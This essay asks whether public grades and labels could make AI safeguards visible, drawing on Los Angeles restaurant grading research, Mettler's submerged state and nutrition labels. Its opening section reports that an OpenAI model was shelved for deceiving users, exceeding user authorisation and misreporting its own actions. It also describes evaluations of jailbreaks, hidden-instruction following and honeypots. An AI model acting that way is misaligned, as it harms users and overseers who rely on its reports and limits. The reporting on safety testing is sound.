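# Public grades and labels as a way to make AI oversight visible

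## Why AI safeguards are hard to see and what a public grade might change

Public grades and labels are marks that sum up a technical inspection for people who took no part in it. Examples include the letter card in a restaurant window, the Energy Star logo on a refrigerator and the nutrition panel on a cereal box. Governments usually introduce them to help shoppers choose. A mark can also have a political effect, because people who see it may come to value the inspection behind it. Energy Star, for example, had defenders when the US government moved to end it in 2025. Outside groups now grade AI companies too, as the nonprofit Future of Life Institute does in its AI Safety Index. It is an open question whether such grades could win defenders for AI safeguards, the tests, limits, audits and rules intended to keep an AI system or its developer from causing serious harm.

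One such safeguard became public on 28 September 2026, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was scrapping the release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over concerns that researchers had raised during internal testing, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). OpenAI had planned the release for October. It confirmed the decision only after the Journal's story, according to Ray's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than before but fell short in staying within what the user had authorised and in how it reported its work to the user. Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* carried her remarks, along with the Journal's finding that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and did not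 always accurately disclose its own actions.

Seven weeks earlier, in August, OpenAI had chosen to disclose similar news itself. It told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, then unreleased, and that it was pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. The September news came out when a newspaper chose to publish it. Someone who used ChatGPT in both months but didn't follow technology news would have had no way of knowing about either event.

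### What the safeguards consist of

Much of the work is evaluation, the structured testing of what a model can do and how it behaves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the September technical report on the company's flagship model, describes tests of whether the model can be talked out of its restrictions, whether it follows instructions hidden in material it reads, whether it deceives users when its search tool is broken, and whether it takes a planted opportunity to misbehave, called a honeypot, in the middle of difficult problems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, ran some of the tests. All of this is public, but a reader has to get through seventy pages to reach the chapter on the most dangerous capabilities.

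OpenAI sorts models into tiers for those capabilities. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules, a model is in the second tier for hacking if, for example, it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model in the third tier can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems with no human help. Before release, the company runs tests with pass marks set in advance. A low score helps rule out the higher tier. If a model scores high, staff look for other evidence, such as attacks by human experts or tests by outsiders, because the score alone does not prove that the model has reached that tier. In some cases where doubt remained, OpenAI has treated the model as though it had reached the higher tier. It followed the same logic in its August announcement about Astra.

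If the risk remaining after all precautions is above the acceptable level, OpenAI commits not to deploy the model until further measures bring the risk down. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. OpenAI's *Safety Overview* for GPT-6 Astra also describes an earlier alignment evaluation, which tests whether the model behaves as its developers intend and can block a model even from internal use.

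Audits are the third element and the least settled. Outside firms already check OpenAI's information security against general industry standards. Under the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company "may" seek external experts' views on the safety of its models, but is not required to. OpenAI has announced support for California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors, which suggests that much of the system for auditing model safety does not exist yet.

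Users do not notice AI safeguards working, partly because of secrecy but also because the harms they are meant to prevent are rare and large. OpenAI's definition of these harms includes incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. On almost any given day, no such incident would occur even without safeguards. A customer who opened ChatGPT in October 2026 and did not find GPT-6.1 Astra had lost a product but could not point to any injury that the decision not to offer it had prevented.

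The publishing rules make this worse. OpenAI publishes its assessments when a model launches, so a model that never launches gets no system card. Refusing to release a model is the strongest safeguard, yet it leaves the least public evidence. Jain's quoted remarks named two faults but gave no scores or pass mark, so an outsider could not tell from them what standard the model had to meet, or whether the next model faced the same one. The public would be about as unlikely to notice the loss of a safeguard. OpenAI promises to publish any material change to its framework, with its reasons, in a changelog within 30 days, but hardly anyone outside the field reads changelogs.

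### The submerged state and the people who defend a policy

Suzanne Mettler, a political scientist at Cornell University, studied a similar lack of awareness in American social policy. She calls government policies the "submerged state" when their beneficiaries do not see government at work in them. *Reconstituting the Submerged State* (Mettler, 2010) applies the term to federal policies that subsidise or reward private activity, many of them in the tax code.

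One of her examples is the home mortgage interest deduction. Homeowners subtract their mortgage interest from their taxable income and pay less tax, without receiving a cheque or a visit from an official. Mettler's *Revealing the Submerged State* notes that a large majority of the benefit in 2005 went to households with incomes of $100,000 or more. According to WNYC Studios' *What is the Submerged State?*, the deduction cost the federal government $71 billion in 2015, while Section 8, which helps poorer tenants with rent, cost just under $30 billion. Yet the tenants are more likely than the homeowners to think of themselves as receiving government help.

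The opposite case is the G.I. Bill, which paid for the education and training of soldiers returning from the Second World War. About half of the fifteen million returning veterans used it. Mettler's *20,000 leagues under the state* describes one of them, Sam Marchesi, who had left school after eighth grade to support his family, served in the Pacific, and then trained in architectural drawing under the Bill. A veteran in his position knew that the government had paid for his training.

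Political scientists use the term policy feedback for the way a policy, once in place, changes who supports it and how strongly. Paul Pierson's phrase for this is "effect becomes cause". Farrell (2011), in *Neo-Liberalism, the Submerged State and the Politics of Nudge*, explained the phrase as policies producing constituencies that go on to demand more policies. A constituency here is a set of people or organisations who know they benefit from a policy and will act to keep it. Farrell read Mettler as worrying that submerged policies prevent this feedback, because people who cannot see what government does for them are hard to organise in its support.

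The idea behind grading AI is that if invisible policies lack defenders, a visible grade might create some. This is plausible, but it is harder to achieve in practice than it sounds, and a hasty version of the argument goes wrong in several places.

Submerged policies are often well defended. In a review of Mettler's book, the University of Oxford's politics blog describes them as highly resistant to reform, and Farrell notes that they let politicians buy off private interests that would otherwise oppose a change. They lack defenders among the general public, but can do without them as long as a few well-organised groups know exactly what they gain. AI safeguards are in a weaker position than the mortgage deduction, because their benefit is spread thinly over everyone, while the product delays they cause fall on a handful of companies that notice them at once.

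The bigger difference is in the kind of benefit. Mettler wrote about money and services that go to particular people. A government could print the value of the deduction on each homeowner's tax return. A safeguard prevents a harm, and nobody can identify who would otherwise have suffered it. A grade could show only that a company was inspected or met a standard, which is at best a stand-in for the benefit, and people would have to believe in the danger before they valued the grade. In the Astra case, the inspector was also the developer. Newspaper readers saw a cautious company, but not whatever part the laws behind its framework had played.

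Making safeguards visible can also reduce support for them. Farrell points out that a libertarian might welcome the exposure of hidden programmes, expecting voters to like them less. Similarly, a customer who learns that a safety test held back a better AI model might resent the test. Mettler ran a survey experiment on whether a little information changes what people think of hidden policies, but those policies were tax benefits, so the results may not apply to rules about releasing software.

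Mettler's objection to "nudges" is an even bigger problem for anyone who favours labels. Nudges are small changes in how choices are presented, such as enrolling workers in a pension unless they opt out. In the passages that Farrell quotes, Mettler grants that nudges can be useful but complains that they treat people mainly as consumers, when democracy needs citizens who know what their representatives do for them. A product label is also aimed at consumers, who might follow it for years without asking who issues it or what law stands behind it, and the policy would then be as submerged as before. Schmitt, reviewing Mettler's book, adds that she wanted a change in how government is built and would not have been satisfied with a campaign to advertise its good works. By that standard, a grade that only publicises what companies already do is advertising. The grade would have to be part of the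 oversight, with a real inspection behind it and some consequence for a bad result.

Policy feedback can strengthen bad policies as well as good ones. Farrell suggested that the freeing of financial markets in the 1980s and 1990s strengthened an industry that then pressed successfully for further concessions, though he offered this as a hypothesis and knew of no history that had settled it. A lenient AI grade could work the same way. Companies that had earned an easy A would defend the grade and fight attempts to make it harder to earn.

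### Four forms of public mark

The effect of a public mark depends largely on its kind. A grade places the thing inspected on an ordered scale, like the A, B and C cards in the windows of Los Angeles County restaurants. A seal, such as Energy Star, appears only on products that meet a standard. A product without one may have failed, or its maker may never have applied. A warning, such as the health message on a cigarette packet, identifies a danger and normally has to be required by law, because few sellers would volunteer one. A panel of facts, such as the Nutrition Facts box on American packaged food, lists measured quantities, and readers judge for themselves.

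Suppose an evaluator finds that a model goes beyond its instructions in 3 trials out of 100 (an invented figure). A panel would show that number. A grade might convert it to a B, which would let readers compare the model with a rival quickly but wouldn't tell them what either had done wrong. The model would earn a seal if the limit were 5 but not if it were 2, and a model just inside the limit would get the same seal as one with a perfect record. A warning that the model may exceed its instructions might apply to every model on the market. Each step away from the panel makes the mark easier to read and gives more power to the issuer, which sets the criteria and awards the mark.

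The forms probably also differ in how much support they get from companies. Any company with a seal on its products has some reason to want the seal to survive, but one with a D or a compulsory warning on its packaging has a reason to want the scheme abolished.

No model safety label could have given OpenAI credit for holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, because such a label attaches to one model or product, and this one was not on sale. Only a developer rating, which grades a company's safety practices as a whole, could have done so, and only if the issuer had learned of the decision.

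### From measurement to political defence

Seven things have to happen before a grade can protect the safeguard behind it.

1. Measurement: somebody tests the product or company, and the test tracks the harm that matters.
2. Grade: the issuer turns the results into a mark that separates good performers from bad ones.
3. Display: the mark appears where people will see it, ideally at the moment they choose.
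4. Buyer response: customers understand the mark and some of them act on it.
5. Producer response: companies improve what they sell, and not just their score.
6. Political support: voters or organisations connect the benefit with the programme and want to keep it.
7. Survival under attack: when someone moves to weaken or abolish the programme, those supporters find out in time, act, and have enough weight to win.

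A break at any of these links can defeat the political aim. Even a flawless evaluation fails at the display link if it appears only in an appendix. A prominent grade that every company passes fails earlier, at the grade itself, and more publicity would only spread the misinformation. A scheme might succeed through the first five links, with informed buyers and safer products, and still have no one to defend it in a budget fight because its users thought the mark was the manufacturer's own. As an arbitrary example, if each link independently held four times out of five, the whole chain would hold about one time in five.

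The links are not really independent, though, and a grade can have an effect without all of them. A company may clean up its practices because its managers fear a bad grade in the press, even if no customer changes supplier. Organised supporters may also save a programme that most voters never think about, so the sixth link is easier to satisfy than it sounds. A few trade associations, insurers or large corporate customers with something to lose might have more influence in a legislature than a million people who vaguely recognise a logo.

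## How restaurant inspections become letter grades, and what the grades achieved

Los Angeles County inspected its restaurants for years before diners could see the results. Mayson Kodama, a manager in the county health department, told Vu (1998), in *Westwood merchants get graded*, that kitchen conditions had been "always something between the restaurants and the Health Department". In 1998 the county began posting letter grades in restaurant windows. Because the inspections came before the grades, Los Angeles is a good place to study the effect of displaying the results, which economists have argued about ever since.

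### From a television exposé to a card in the window

On three consecutive evenings in November 1997, a local station, CBS 2 News, broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens under the title "Behind the Kitchen Door". The county's Board of Supervisors voted unanimously for compulsory grade cards on 16 December, and the ordinance took effect on 16 January 1998, two months after the first broadcast. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) gives these dates.

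The California Restaurant Association and many local restaurant groups opposed the ordinance, according to the Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing Restaurant Hygiene to Protect Public Health*. It passed under pressure from a public that had just seen the kitchens on television. Years of inspection reports describing similar conditions had not produced such pressure.

Each of the county's 88 incorporated cities could choose whether to adopt the ordinance. Inspectors issued grade cards everywhere, but restaurant owners did not have to display them in cities that had not adopted it. By the end of 1998, about 80 per cent of the restaurants that Jin and Leslie studied were in cities that made posting compulsory. LAist's *LA County health grade colors have changed. Here’s what it all means* lists seven small cities that still had not adopted the ordinance when it was published. Long Beach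 and Pasadena run their own inspections.

### How a score becomes a letter

In Los Angeles County, an inspector arrives unannounced and starts from 100 points. Until July 1997, the inspector could deduct up to 40 points based on a general impression of the restaurant. The county then dropped that item and kept only fixed deductions for specific violations. When the county introduced grade cards, inspectors deducted 5 points for food at the wrong temperature, 3 for evidence of cockroaches, and 2 for a working but dirty toilet. Under the present scale, set out in the county Department of Public Health's *Reference Guide for the Food Official Inspection Report*, they deduct 4 points for a major violation that poses an imminent health hazard, 2 for a minor version of the same kind of violation, and 1 for a low-risk violation.

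A score of 90 or more earns an A, 80 to 89 a B, and 70 to 79 a C. A restaurant that scores below 70 gets no letter and must post its numerical score. In 1998, the county would close a restaurant after two consecutive scores below 60, or immediately for a severe problem such as an infestation.

The card stays up until the next routine inspection, which can be months away. The owner of Thai Cuisine told Vu that the restaurant's C was fair. The owner had since replaced the refrigerator and the rice cooker, but was still losing customers while waiting for the inspector to come back. Later that year the county began letting owners request one extra inspection a year for $161.

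Another restaurant, Italian Express, got a B partly because the inspector arrived during a busy lunch while a delivery sat outside the freezer. The manager said the food would have gone in within minutes. Kodama agreed that inspections were "a hit or miss thing".

When a restaurant's score is near a threshold, a second inspection can raise its grade by chance. Suppose, as an invented example, that a restaurant's true score, the average it would get over many visits, is 88. Scores from single visits follow a bell curve around that average, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 4 points. An A requires 90, half a standard deviation above the restaurant's average, so the restaurant gets an A on 31 per cent of visits. If the owner can have a second visit and keep the better result, the restaurant misses the A only when both visits fall short, which happens 48 per cent of the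 time (0.69 × 0.69). Its chance of an A therefore rises to 52 per cent without the kitchen becoming any cleaner.

Now add a neighbour with a true score of 92. After one visit each, the cleaner restaurant is the only one with an A 48 per cent of the time. Both have an A 21 per cent of the time, and in about one case in ten only the dirtier restaurant has one. When both owners can use a second visit, that last kind of error falls to 5 per cent, but both restaurants now show an A 47 per cent of the time. Re-inspection protects good restaurants from bad luck, and the price is that the letters separate good from middling less often. (A real second visit is not a pure lottery, since most owners would fix something first.)

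A restaurant that scores 89 gets a different letter from one that scores 90, even though the two are almost identical, while restaurants that score 90 and 100 get the same letter. This happens whenever an issuer rounds scores into letters, including when it grades AI companies.

### The first verdict: higher scores, more revenue, fewer patients

Jin and Leslie had records of every county inspection from 1996 to 1998, the quarterly revenue of 13,544 restaurants, taken from confidential sales-tax data, and hospital admissions across California from 1995 to 1999.

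Average inspection scores rose from about 75 to about 90 over the three years, mostly because the scoring rules changed. The July 1997 change added about 8 points, and a smaller change in March 1998 added another 2. After allowing for both, Jin and Leslie found that scores rose by 4.4 points where posting the cards was compulsory and by 3.25 in cities where it was voluntary.

The revenue figures are the best evidence that diners heeded the grades. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. Under compulsory posting, revenue at a restaurant with an A was 5.7 per cent higher than before, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. A restaurant with a B gained 0.7 per cent and one with a C lost 1 per cent. These are modest sums, but probably large enough for an owner to care about. Kodama told Vu that restaurants with an A had phoned the department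 to accuse lower-graded rivals of stealing their cards, though he said the accusation was baseless.

Where posting was voluntary, an A raised revenue by 3.3 per cent, and restaurants with lower grades did not do clearly worse. Economists' unravelling argument predicts that sellers will disclose their quality voluntarily because buyers assume the worst of those who don't. Jin and Leslie suspected that diners did not assume the worst. News coverage had stressed that posting was compulsory, so people may have thought that a restaurant with no grade in its window had not been inspected yet. Hygiene scores improved almost as much in the voluntary cities as in the compulsory ones, which fits unravelling better, but owners in the voluntary cities may have been preparing for a rule they expected soon. Jin and Leslie did not consider their results strong evidence either way.

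In October 1998, Jonathan Fielding, the county's director of public health, said that the grades had made food safer. The only evidence he could offer was that restaurants were getting higher grades, as the Los Angeles Times' *Inspection Grades Up for Eateries in County* reported. But higher grades could mean either cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors.

Inspectors appear to have been lenient near the grade cutoffs. Before the cards, the distribution of scores was smooth. Afterwards it had a large spike at exactly 90 and a smaller one at 80. Jin and Leslie thought it far more plausible that inspectors were overlooking a violation to spare a restaurant a B than that owners were cleaning just enough to reach 90. In the invented example, an inspector who forgives up to two points lowers the real threshold for an A to 88. The restaurant with a true score of 88 then gets an A half the time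 with one visit and three-quarters of the time with two.

Jin and Leslie therefore turned to hospital records, which inspectors could not influence. Admissions for digestive illnesses that people nearly always catch from food fell 13 per cent in Los Angeles, from 405 in 1997 to 351 in 1998, while they rose 3 per cent elsewhere in California. After adjusting for other differences, Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory posting of grades had cut these admissions by about 20 per cent. They also concluded that some kitchens must have improved, because diners moving to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole fall.

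### The salmonella outbreak behind the health result

The challenge came from Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, who had believed the result. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), they describe planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle and the surrounding King County, in which they wanted to count hospital admissions. They calculated that admissions vary so much from year to year that even a 20 per cent effect would be hard to detect. To find out why Los Angeles had been different, they extended the hospital data to cover 1983 to 2009 and added decades of illness reports that state law requires from doctors and laboratories.

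The longer record shows that southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history in the early 1990s. The main cause appears to have been contamination at a single large egg ranch. Cases peaked around 1994, just before Jin and Leslie's data begin, and then fell for years as egg producers introduced testing and vaccination. Los Angeles introduced its cards during this decline. Northern California, which made up much of the comparison group, had no such decline because it had not had the outbreak.

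Neighbouring Orange County had the same outbreak but did not grade its restaurants. Its reported salmonella rate fell from 20.3 cases per 100,000 people in 1997 to 12.0 in 1998, a drop of about 41 per cent. The rate in Los Angeles fell from 20.0 to 16.1, or about 20 per cent.

Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test, which applies a statistical method to places where there is no effect to find. They applied Jin and Leslie's model to the other Southern California counties as though those counties had introduced grade cards in 1998. None had changed its policy that year (San Diego and Riverside had graded restaurants for decades, and others, like Orange, did not grade at all). The model still estimated a large and statistically significant fall in hospital admissions for foodborne illness, about the same size as the one for Los Angeles.

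A second problem lay in the model itself. The reasoning behind it is a triple difference. First take the change in foodborne admissions in Los Angeles after January 1998 and subtract the change in the comparison counties. Then do the same for other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, which restaurant hygiene should not affect. Finally subtract the second result from the first:

Effect of grading = (change in foodborne, Los Angeles − change in foodborne, comparison) − (change in other digestive, Los Angeles − change in other digestive, comparison)

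Jin and Leslie's equation left out a term that would have allowed foodborne and other digestive admissions in the comparison counties to follow different trends. In reality, one was falling and the other rising. The table shows changes in logarithms for 1995 to 1999, with the rest of Southern California as the comparison, so −0.19 means a fall of a little under 19 per cent.

| Model and type of admission | Los Angeles | Rest of Southern California | Difference |
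|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, foodborne | −0.20 | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Original model, other digestive | +0.09 | −0.05 | +0.14 |
| Full model, foodborne | −0.19 | −0.19 | 0.00 |
| Full model, other digestive | +0.08 | +0.09 | −0.01 |

The −0.05 that appears twice is an average of a real fall of 0.19 and a real rise of 0.09, and it describes neither. With it, the estimated effect of grading is −0.28. With the missing term restored, the effect is +0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. (The sums differ slightly from the table because of rounding.)

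When Ho and colleagues restored the missing term but kept the original list of diseases and the rest of California as the comparison, the estimate for compulsory posting shrank from −0.31 to −0.20 and was still statistically significant. The effect disappeared only when they also accounted for the outbreak, either by using Southern California as the comparison or by adding campylobacter, a very common foodborne infection that Jin and Leslie had left out.

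Ho and colleagues removed the evidence that the cards had a large health benefit, but the null result does not rule out a moderate one. With Southern California as the comparison for 1995 to 1999, the estimated effect of compulsory posting is 0.00 with a standard error of 0.10, so the data are compatible with anything from a fall in admissions of roughly 18 per cent to a rise of roughly 22 per cent. Los Angeles had fewer than 450 of these admissions a year, few enough that a moderate benefit could go undetected.

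Jin and Leslie's findings on inspection scores and revenue still stand as published. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine either finding or offer evidence against it.

The scores are hard to attribute to the cards alone, though, because the county took other measures after the broadcast, which Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2018) describe in an online appendix to the paper. The ordinance that created the cards also required restaurant managers to take a food-safety course. The health department announced zero tolerance, closed restaurants at three times the usual rate and hired dozens of extra inspectors. Its head called the package a "Marshall Plan for restaurant inspections". Fear of closure may therefore be part of the reason kitchens were cleaner in 1998. The revenue result is harder to explain this way, because a general crackdown would not by itself make diners favour restaurants with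 an A.

### Jin and Leslie's reply and the King County trial

In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their conclusion that hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell in Los Angeles relative to the rest of California. They acknowledged that the fall was pronounced only in comparison with central and northern California, and insignificant in comparison with the rest of Southern California. They suggested this might be because the Los Angeles rule had also made restaurants safer across Southern California.

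Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) replied in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, within days after the exchange appeared. They quoted Jin and Leslie's concession that results with the missing term were "more trustworthy". They extended the new tests back by only two years, to 1993, to include the peak of the outbreak. The extended tests showed that Los Angeles and the north were clearly following different trends before the cards existed, so the north could not serve as a comparison.

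Their best argument against spillovers is about timing. Los Angeles had more than 20,000 restaurants, and inspectors reached each of them once or twice a year, so the cards took months to go up. A benefit that spread from Los Angeles should have appeared there first and reached other counties later and more weakly. Yet in the original model, the effect is the same size across the whole region in the first quarter of 1998. San Diego is also 120 miles from Los Angeles, a long way for the benefit to spread. Spillovers that large would also undermine the 2003 study, which compared places where cards were compulsory with places, often next door, where they were not. A fading regional outbreak explains all of this more simply.

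Handan-Nader and Ho had further evidence from the King County trial, which they had since completed. It used a stepped-wedge design, in which units switch to a new system at randomly assigned times and those still waiting serve as the comparison. The researchers counted reported illnesses, which are far more common than hospital admissions, and put the trial's chance of detecting a 20 per cent effect at 85 per cent. They found no evidence of any health benefit. This is better evidence than anything from Los Angeles because the timing of the grades was randomised. But the trial tested only one county's grading system, and it could easily have missed a benefit of, say, 5 per cent.

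### Inconsistent inspectors in New York

New York City adopted letter grades in 2010 and allocated $3.2 million for them, which raised its food-safety budget by about 19 per cent. Ho (2012), in *Fudging the Nudge*, found little consistency in the city's inspections. A good score did not meaningfully predict how clean the same restaurant would be later. If that is right, diners can learn something from a grade about conditions on the day of the inspection, but little about conditions when they visit. Ho also found no discernible fall in foodborne illness.

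He also found that posting grades had begun to weaken the inspections themselves. Owners contest grades once they affect a restaurant's income, and the city was moving inspectors away from more serious hazards to settle these disputes.

*Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?* (2015), a New York University draft with contributions from the city's health and finance departments, calls the appeal of restaurant grades intuitive because they make information about sanitary conditions easier to find and may therefore reduce foodborne illness. Ho's findings cast doubt on both claims in New York.

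### When almost everyone has an A

According to the Transparency Policy Project, 58 per cent of Los Angeles restaurants had an A when the programme began, and 83 per cent had one by 2003. Nation's Restaurant News gives a lower early figure, 39.9 per cent of food sellers after six months, so the starting point is uncertain. LAist reported that the county issued more than 120,000 grades from 2022 to 2024, of which 96 per cent were A's, 3 per cent were B's and less than 0.5 per cent were C's. Ho found that almost every restaurant in San Diego also gets an A.

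As more restaurants earn an A, the grade becomes less useful to diners choosing between them. When 58 per cent of restaurants have an A, there is a 49 per cent chance that exactly one of two picked at random has one. That chance falls to 28 per cent when 83 per cent have an A, and to 8 per cent when 96 per cent do. Most pairs of restaurants in Los Angeles now display the same grade.

The grades alone cannot show why this happened. Probably restaurants became cleaner and inspectors became more lenient. Cleaner restaurants would mean that the scheme succeeded and there are few problems left to report. The spike at 90 shows that there was already some leniency in the first year. Even when 96 per cent of grades are A's, a rare B stands out, and an owner may work hard to avoid having the only one on the street. But the grades no longer help diners tell good restaurants from very good ones, and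 owners get no reward for scoring above 90.

Some of those A's were also plainly wrong. The Los Angeles News Group reviewed 21 months of inspection data up to March 2015 and found 1,069 temporary closures or permit suspensions. In 95 per cent of them, the restaurant still had an A or a B, according to LAist's *Why That 'A' Grade At Your Favorite Restaurant May Not Mean Much*. Inspectors deducted 4 points for a major violation, such as a sewage overflow or an infestation, so a restaurant could be closed for two of them and still score 92, an A, if it had no other faults. James Dragan, a county health official, called this confusing to the public and "quite frankly, confusing to us" in LAist's *LA restaurants' health inspection grade curve is about to end*.

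The county corrected the scale in 2016 and began applying the new deductions in January 2017. The Los Angeles County Department of Public Health's *Changes to the Retail Food Facility Grading System* (2016) sets an extra 3-point deduction for two or more major violations, and an extra 7 points for each closure over sewage, vermin or lack of water. Two major violations now take off 11 points, leaving a restaurant with 89. The department also added the inspection date to the card because diners in a survey had asked for it.

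The repair removed the most embarrassing A's, but a score of 89 still earns a B, which the county describes as "generally good". A restaurant closed once for vermin loses 11 points (4 plus 7), so it also scores 89 if the inspector finds nothing else. The 96 per cent figure dates from years after the repair.

Two other changes would go further. Averaging four visits would halve the noise in the invented example. The restaurant with a true score of 88 would then get an A 16 per cent of the time instead of 31, and the one with a true score of 92 would get it 84 per cent of the time instead of 69. But an owner who cleaned up would wait longer for a better card. An issuer could also stop grade inflation by reserving the A for a fixed share of restaurants. A restaurant might then improve and still drop a grade because its rivals had improved more, which would be hard to explain to its owner. Restaurants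 that now get an A easily would probably resist both changes.

### How the disputed result travelled

Public health officials had long been sceptical of restaurant grades. The US Food and Drug Administration recommended grading in its model food code for several decades but dropped the recommendation in 1976 because it doubted that grades were useful. Supporters could now answer such doubts with Jin and Leslie's 20 per cent figure.

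Ho and colleagues found 44 places in seven countries that had considered restaurant hygiene disclosure since 2003. Officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61 per cent of those debates, and news reports nearly always stated it as fact. The health officer of Hamilton, Ontario, was an exception. The officer doubted that anyone could isolate the effect of grading and was not surprised that Los Angeles officials praised their own programme, but Hamilton still adopted grades. In most places, the study was also used to argue for compulsory posting, although it had found little difference between compulsory and voluntary cards.

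Restaurant grading spread largely because of its least secure finding, that it reduced hospital admissions. Its defenders can say today that diners notice the grades and that restaurants with an A earn more, which is a fair case for informing customers but a weaker one for spending a health budget. CityHealth's *A, B, or C?*, a page that urges local policymakers to adopt grading, still says the Los Angeles programme was associated with a 13.1 per cent fall in hospital admissions. That is close to the estimate in a later study that Jin and Leslie wrote with county health staff. Ho and colleagues could not reproduce that estimate from the full data, but they got a similar figure, 14 per cent, when they left out every area and quarter with fewer than three admissions.

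## How buyers and producers respond to labels on food and appliances

A public grade can protect people by leading buyers to choose better products (switching) or producers to improve what they sell (reformulation), in which case buyers may carry on as before. The Los Angeles grade cards could have worked through either or both, but it was hard to tell how much each contributed because the main measure of a kitchen came from the inspectors who issued the grades. Researchers can separate the two effects more easily for food and appliances, because anyone with the right instruments can measure the sugar in a cereal or the electricity a refrigerator uses, and shop tills record what people buy.

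### Why sellers do not disclose everything unprompted

The unravelling argument predicts that sellers will reveal the quality of their products voluntarily, which would leave governments little need to require labels. The economists Grossman and Milgrom each formalized the argument in 1981, according to Dranove and Jin's review of the research, *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (2010).

In a hypothetical market, sellers' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Buyers will pay a dollar per point of quality but cannot see a seller's quality. Each seller can prove its quality for free or stay silent. If everyone stays silent, buyers pay $50, the price of average quality. A seller with a quality of 80 then loses $30 by staying silent, so it discloses, as does every other seller above 50. The remaining silent sellers average 25, so buyers lower their offer to $25. That gives sellers between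 25 and 50 a reason to disclose, and the average falls again. The silent group halves each time until almost every seller has disclosed.

If proving quality costs a seller 10, perhaps for a laboratory test, the seller discloses only when its quality minus 10 is more than buyers pay for a product of undisclosed quality.

| Step | Silent sellers, free proof | Price of silence | Silent sellers, proof costs 10 | Price of silence |
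|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 to 100 | 50 | 0 to 100 | 50 |
| 1 | 0 to 50 | 25 | 0 to 60 | 30 |
| 2 | 0 to 25 | 12.5 | 0 to 40 | 20 |
| 3 | 0 to 12.5 | 6.25 | 0 to 30 | 15 |
| End | Almost none | Near 0 | 0 to 20 | 10 |

When proof costs 10, the process stops at 20. A seller at 20 who pays for proof keeps 10, the same amount buyers pay a seller who stays silent. The cutoff in this market is always twice the cost, so at a cost of 50 nobody would disclose.

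Real markets fall short of this result for several reasons besides cost. Dranove and Jin list eight assumptions behind it, many of them strong. Buyers have to think badly of a seller that discloses nothing, and often they don't. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people played a simple game in which one player could reveal information to another or withhold it. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news, but many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback.

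If some buyers trust silent sellers, many sellers can stay silent. In the earlier example with free proof, suppose half the buyers always value silent sellers at 50. If a silent seller earns the average of what trusting and suspicious buyers would pay, sellers below 33, a third of the market, never disclose. Hospital patients may be similarly trusting. Dranove and Jin suggest that many stubbornly believe their own hospital is above average, even when it publishes no score.

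Sellers can also have reasons to withhold information even when disclosure is free. Two rivals may both stay silent because an open comparison would force them to compete harder on price. Cigarette makers were reluctant to discuss long-term harm even when their own brand was less harmful, since the news would have hurt sales of every brand. A company with a good result this year may worry that people will expect it to publish next year's too.

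A mandatory label deals with most of these problems because it does not rely on buyers to penalize sellers who disclose nothing. It can help buyers and increase competition, often at the expense of profits. But if sellers stay silent only because disclosure is expensive, a mandate wastes money. In the example, a seller with a quality of 5 would have to spend 10 to prove it, even though buyers already guess the average quality of the silent group correctly. A mandate can also discourage testing. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that runs fewer studies of side effects because it would have to publish whatever it found. A law that made AI developers publish every evaluation might have the same effect, unless it also required them to run specific evaluations.

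### From the nutrition panel to front-of-pack marks

Nutrition panels are detailed, but to compare two cereals a shopper has to find both panels, check that the quantities match, and know how much sugar is a lot. Front-of-pack labels save shoppers this work. Nutri-Score, which France and several other European countries use, grades a food from a green A to a red E. Traffic-light labels colour each nutrient separately. Chile requires a separate black warning sign for high levels of sugar, calories, sodium or saturated fat, so a packet can carry up to four.

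*Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes*, a systematic review of research published up to May 2021, covers 156 studies, 101 of them randomised trials. It reports each label's effect as an odds ratio, the number by which the label multiplies the odds of an outcome (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't). The odds ratio for choosing a more healthful product was 1.5 for traffic-light labels and 3.61 for nutrient warnings like Chile's. If 30 per cent of shoppers would pick the healthier product with no label, traffic-light labels would raise that to about 39 per cent and warnings to about 61 per cent.

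For Nutri-Score, the review gives an odds ratio of 0.66 for choosing a less healthful product. On the same imaginary shelf, the share of shoppers choosing such a product would fall from 70 to about 61 per cent, about the same improvement as with traffic lights. The range of plausible values is wide for all three labels, but the ranges for warnings and traffic lights are well separated.

Choosing one healthier product does not necessarily make a person's whole diet healthier, and the estimated effects of labels on calories are more modest than those on individual choices. *The estimated impact of mandatory front-of-pack nutrition labelling policies on adult obesity*, a modelling study for England, used figures from a published meta-analysis to assume that traffic-light labels would cut the calories people buy in packaged food by 6.5 per cent and warning labels by 12.9 per cent. It also assumed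 that neither effect would fade, because evidence on this was lacking.

These figures describe buyers switching products. There is less research on producers reformulating them, and it comes from fewer places. *Front-of-Package Nutrition Labeling and Its Impact on Food Industry Practices*, a 2023 review, found 39 articles on how the industry responds, more than half about Australia and New Zealand. The most useful evidence covering both switching and reformulation comes from Chile.

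### What Chile's warnings changed

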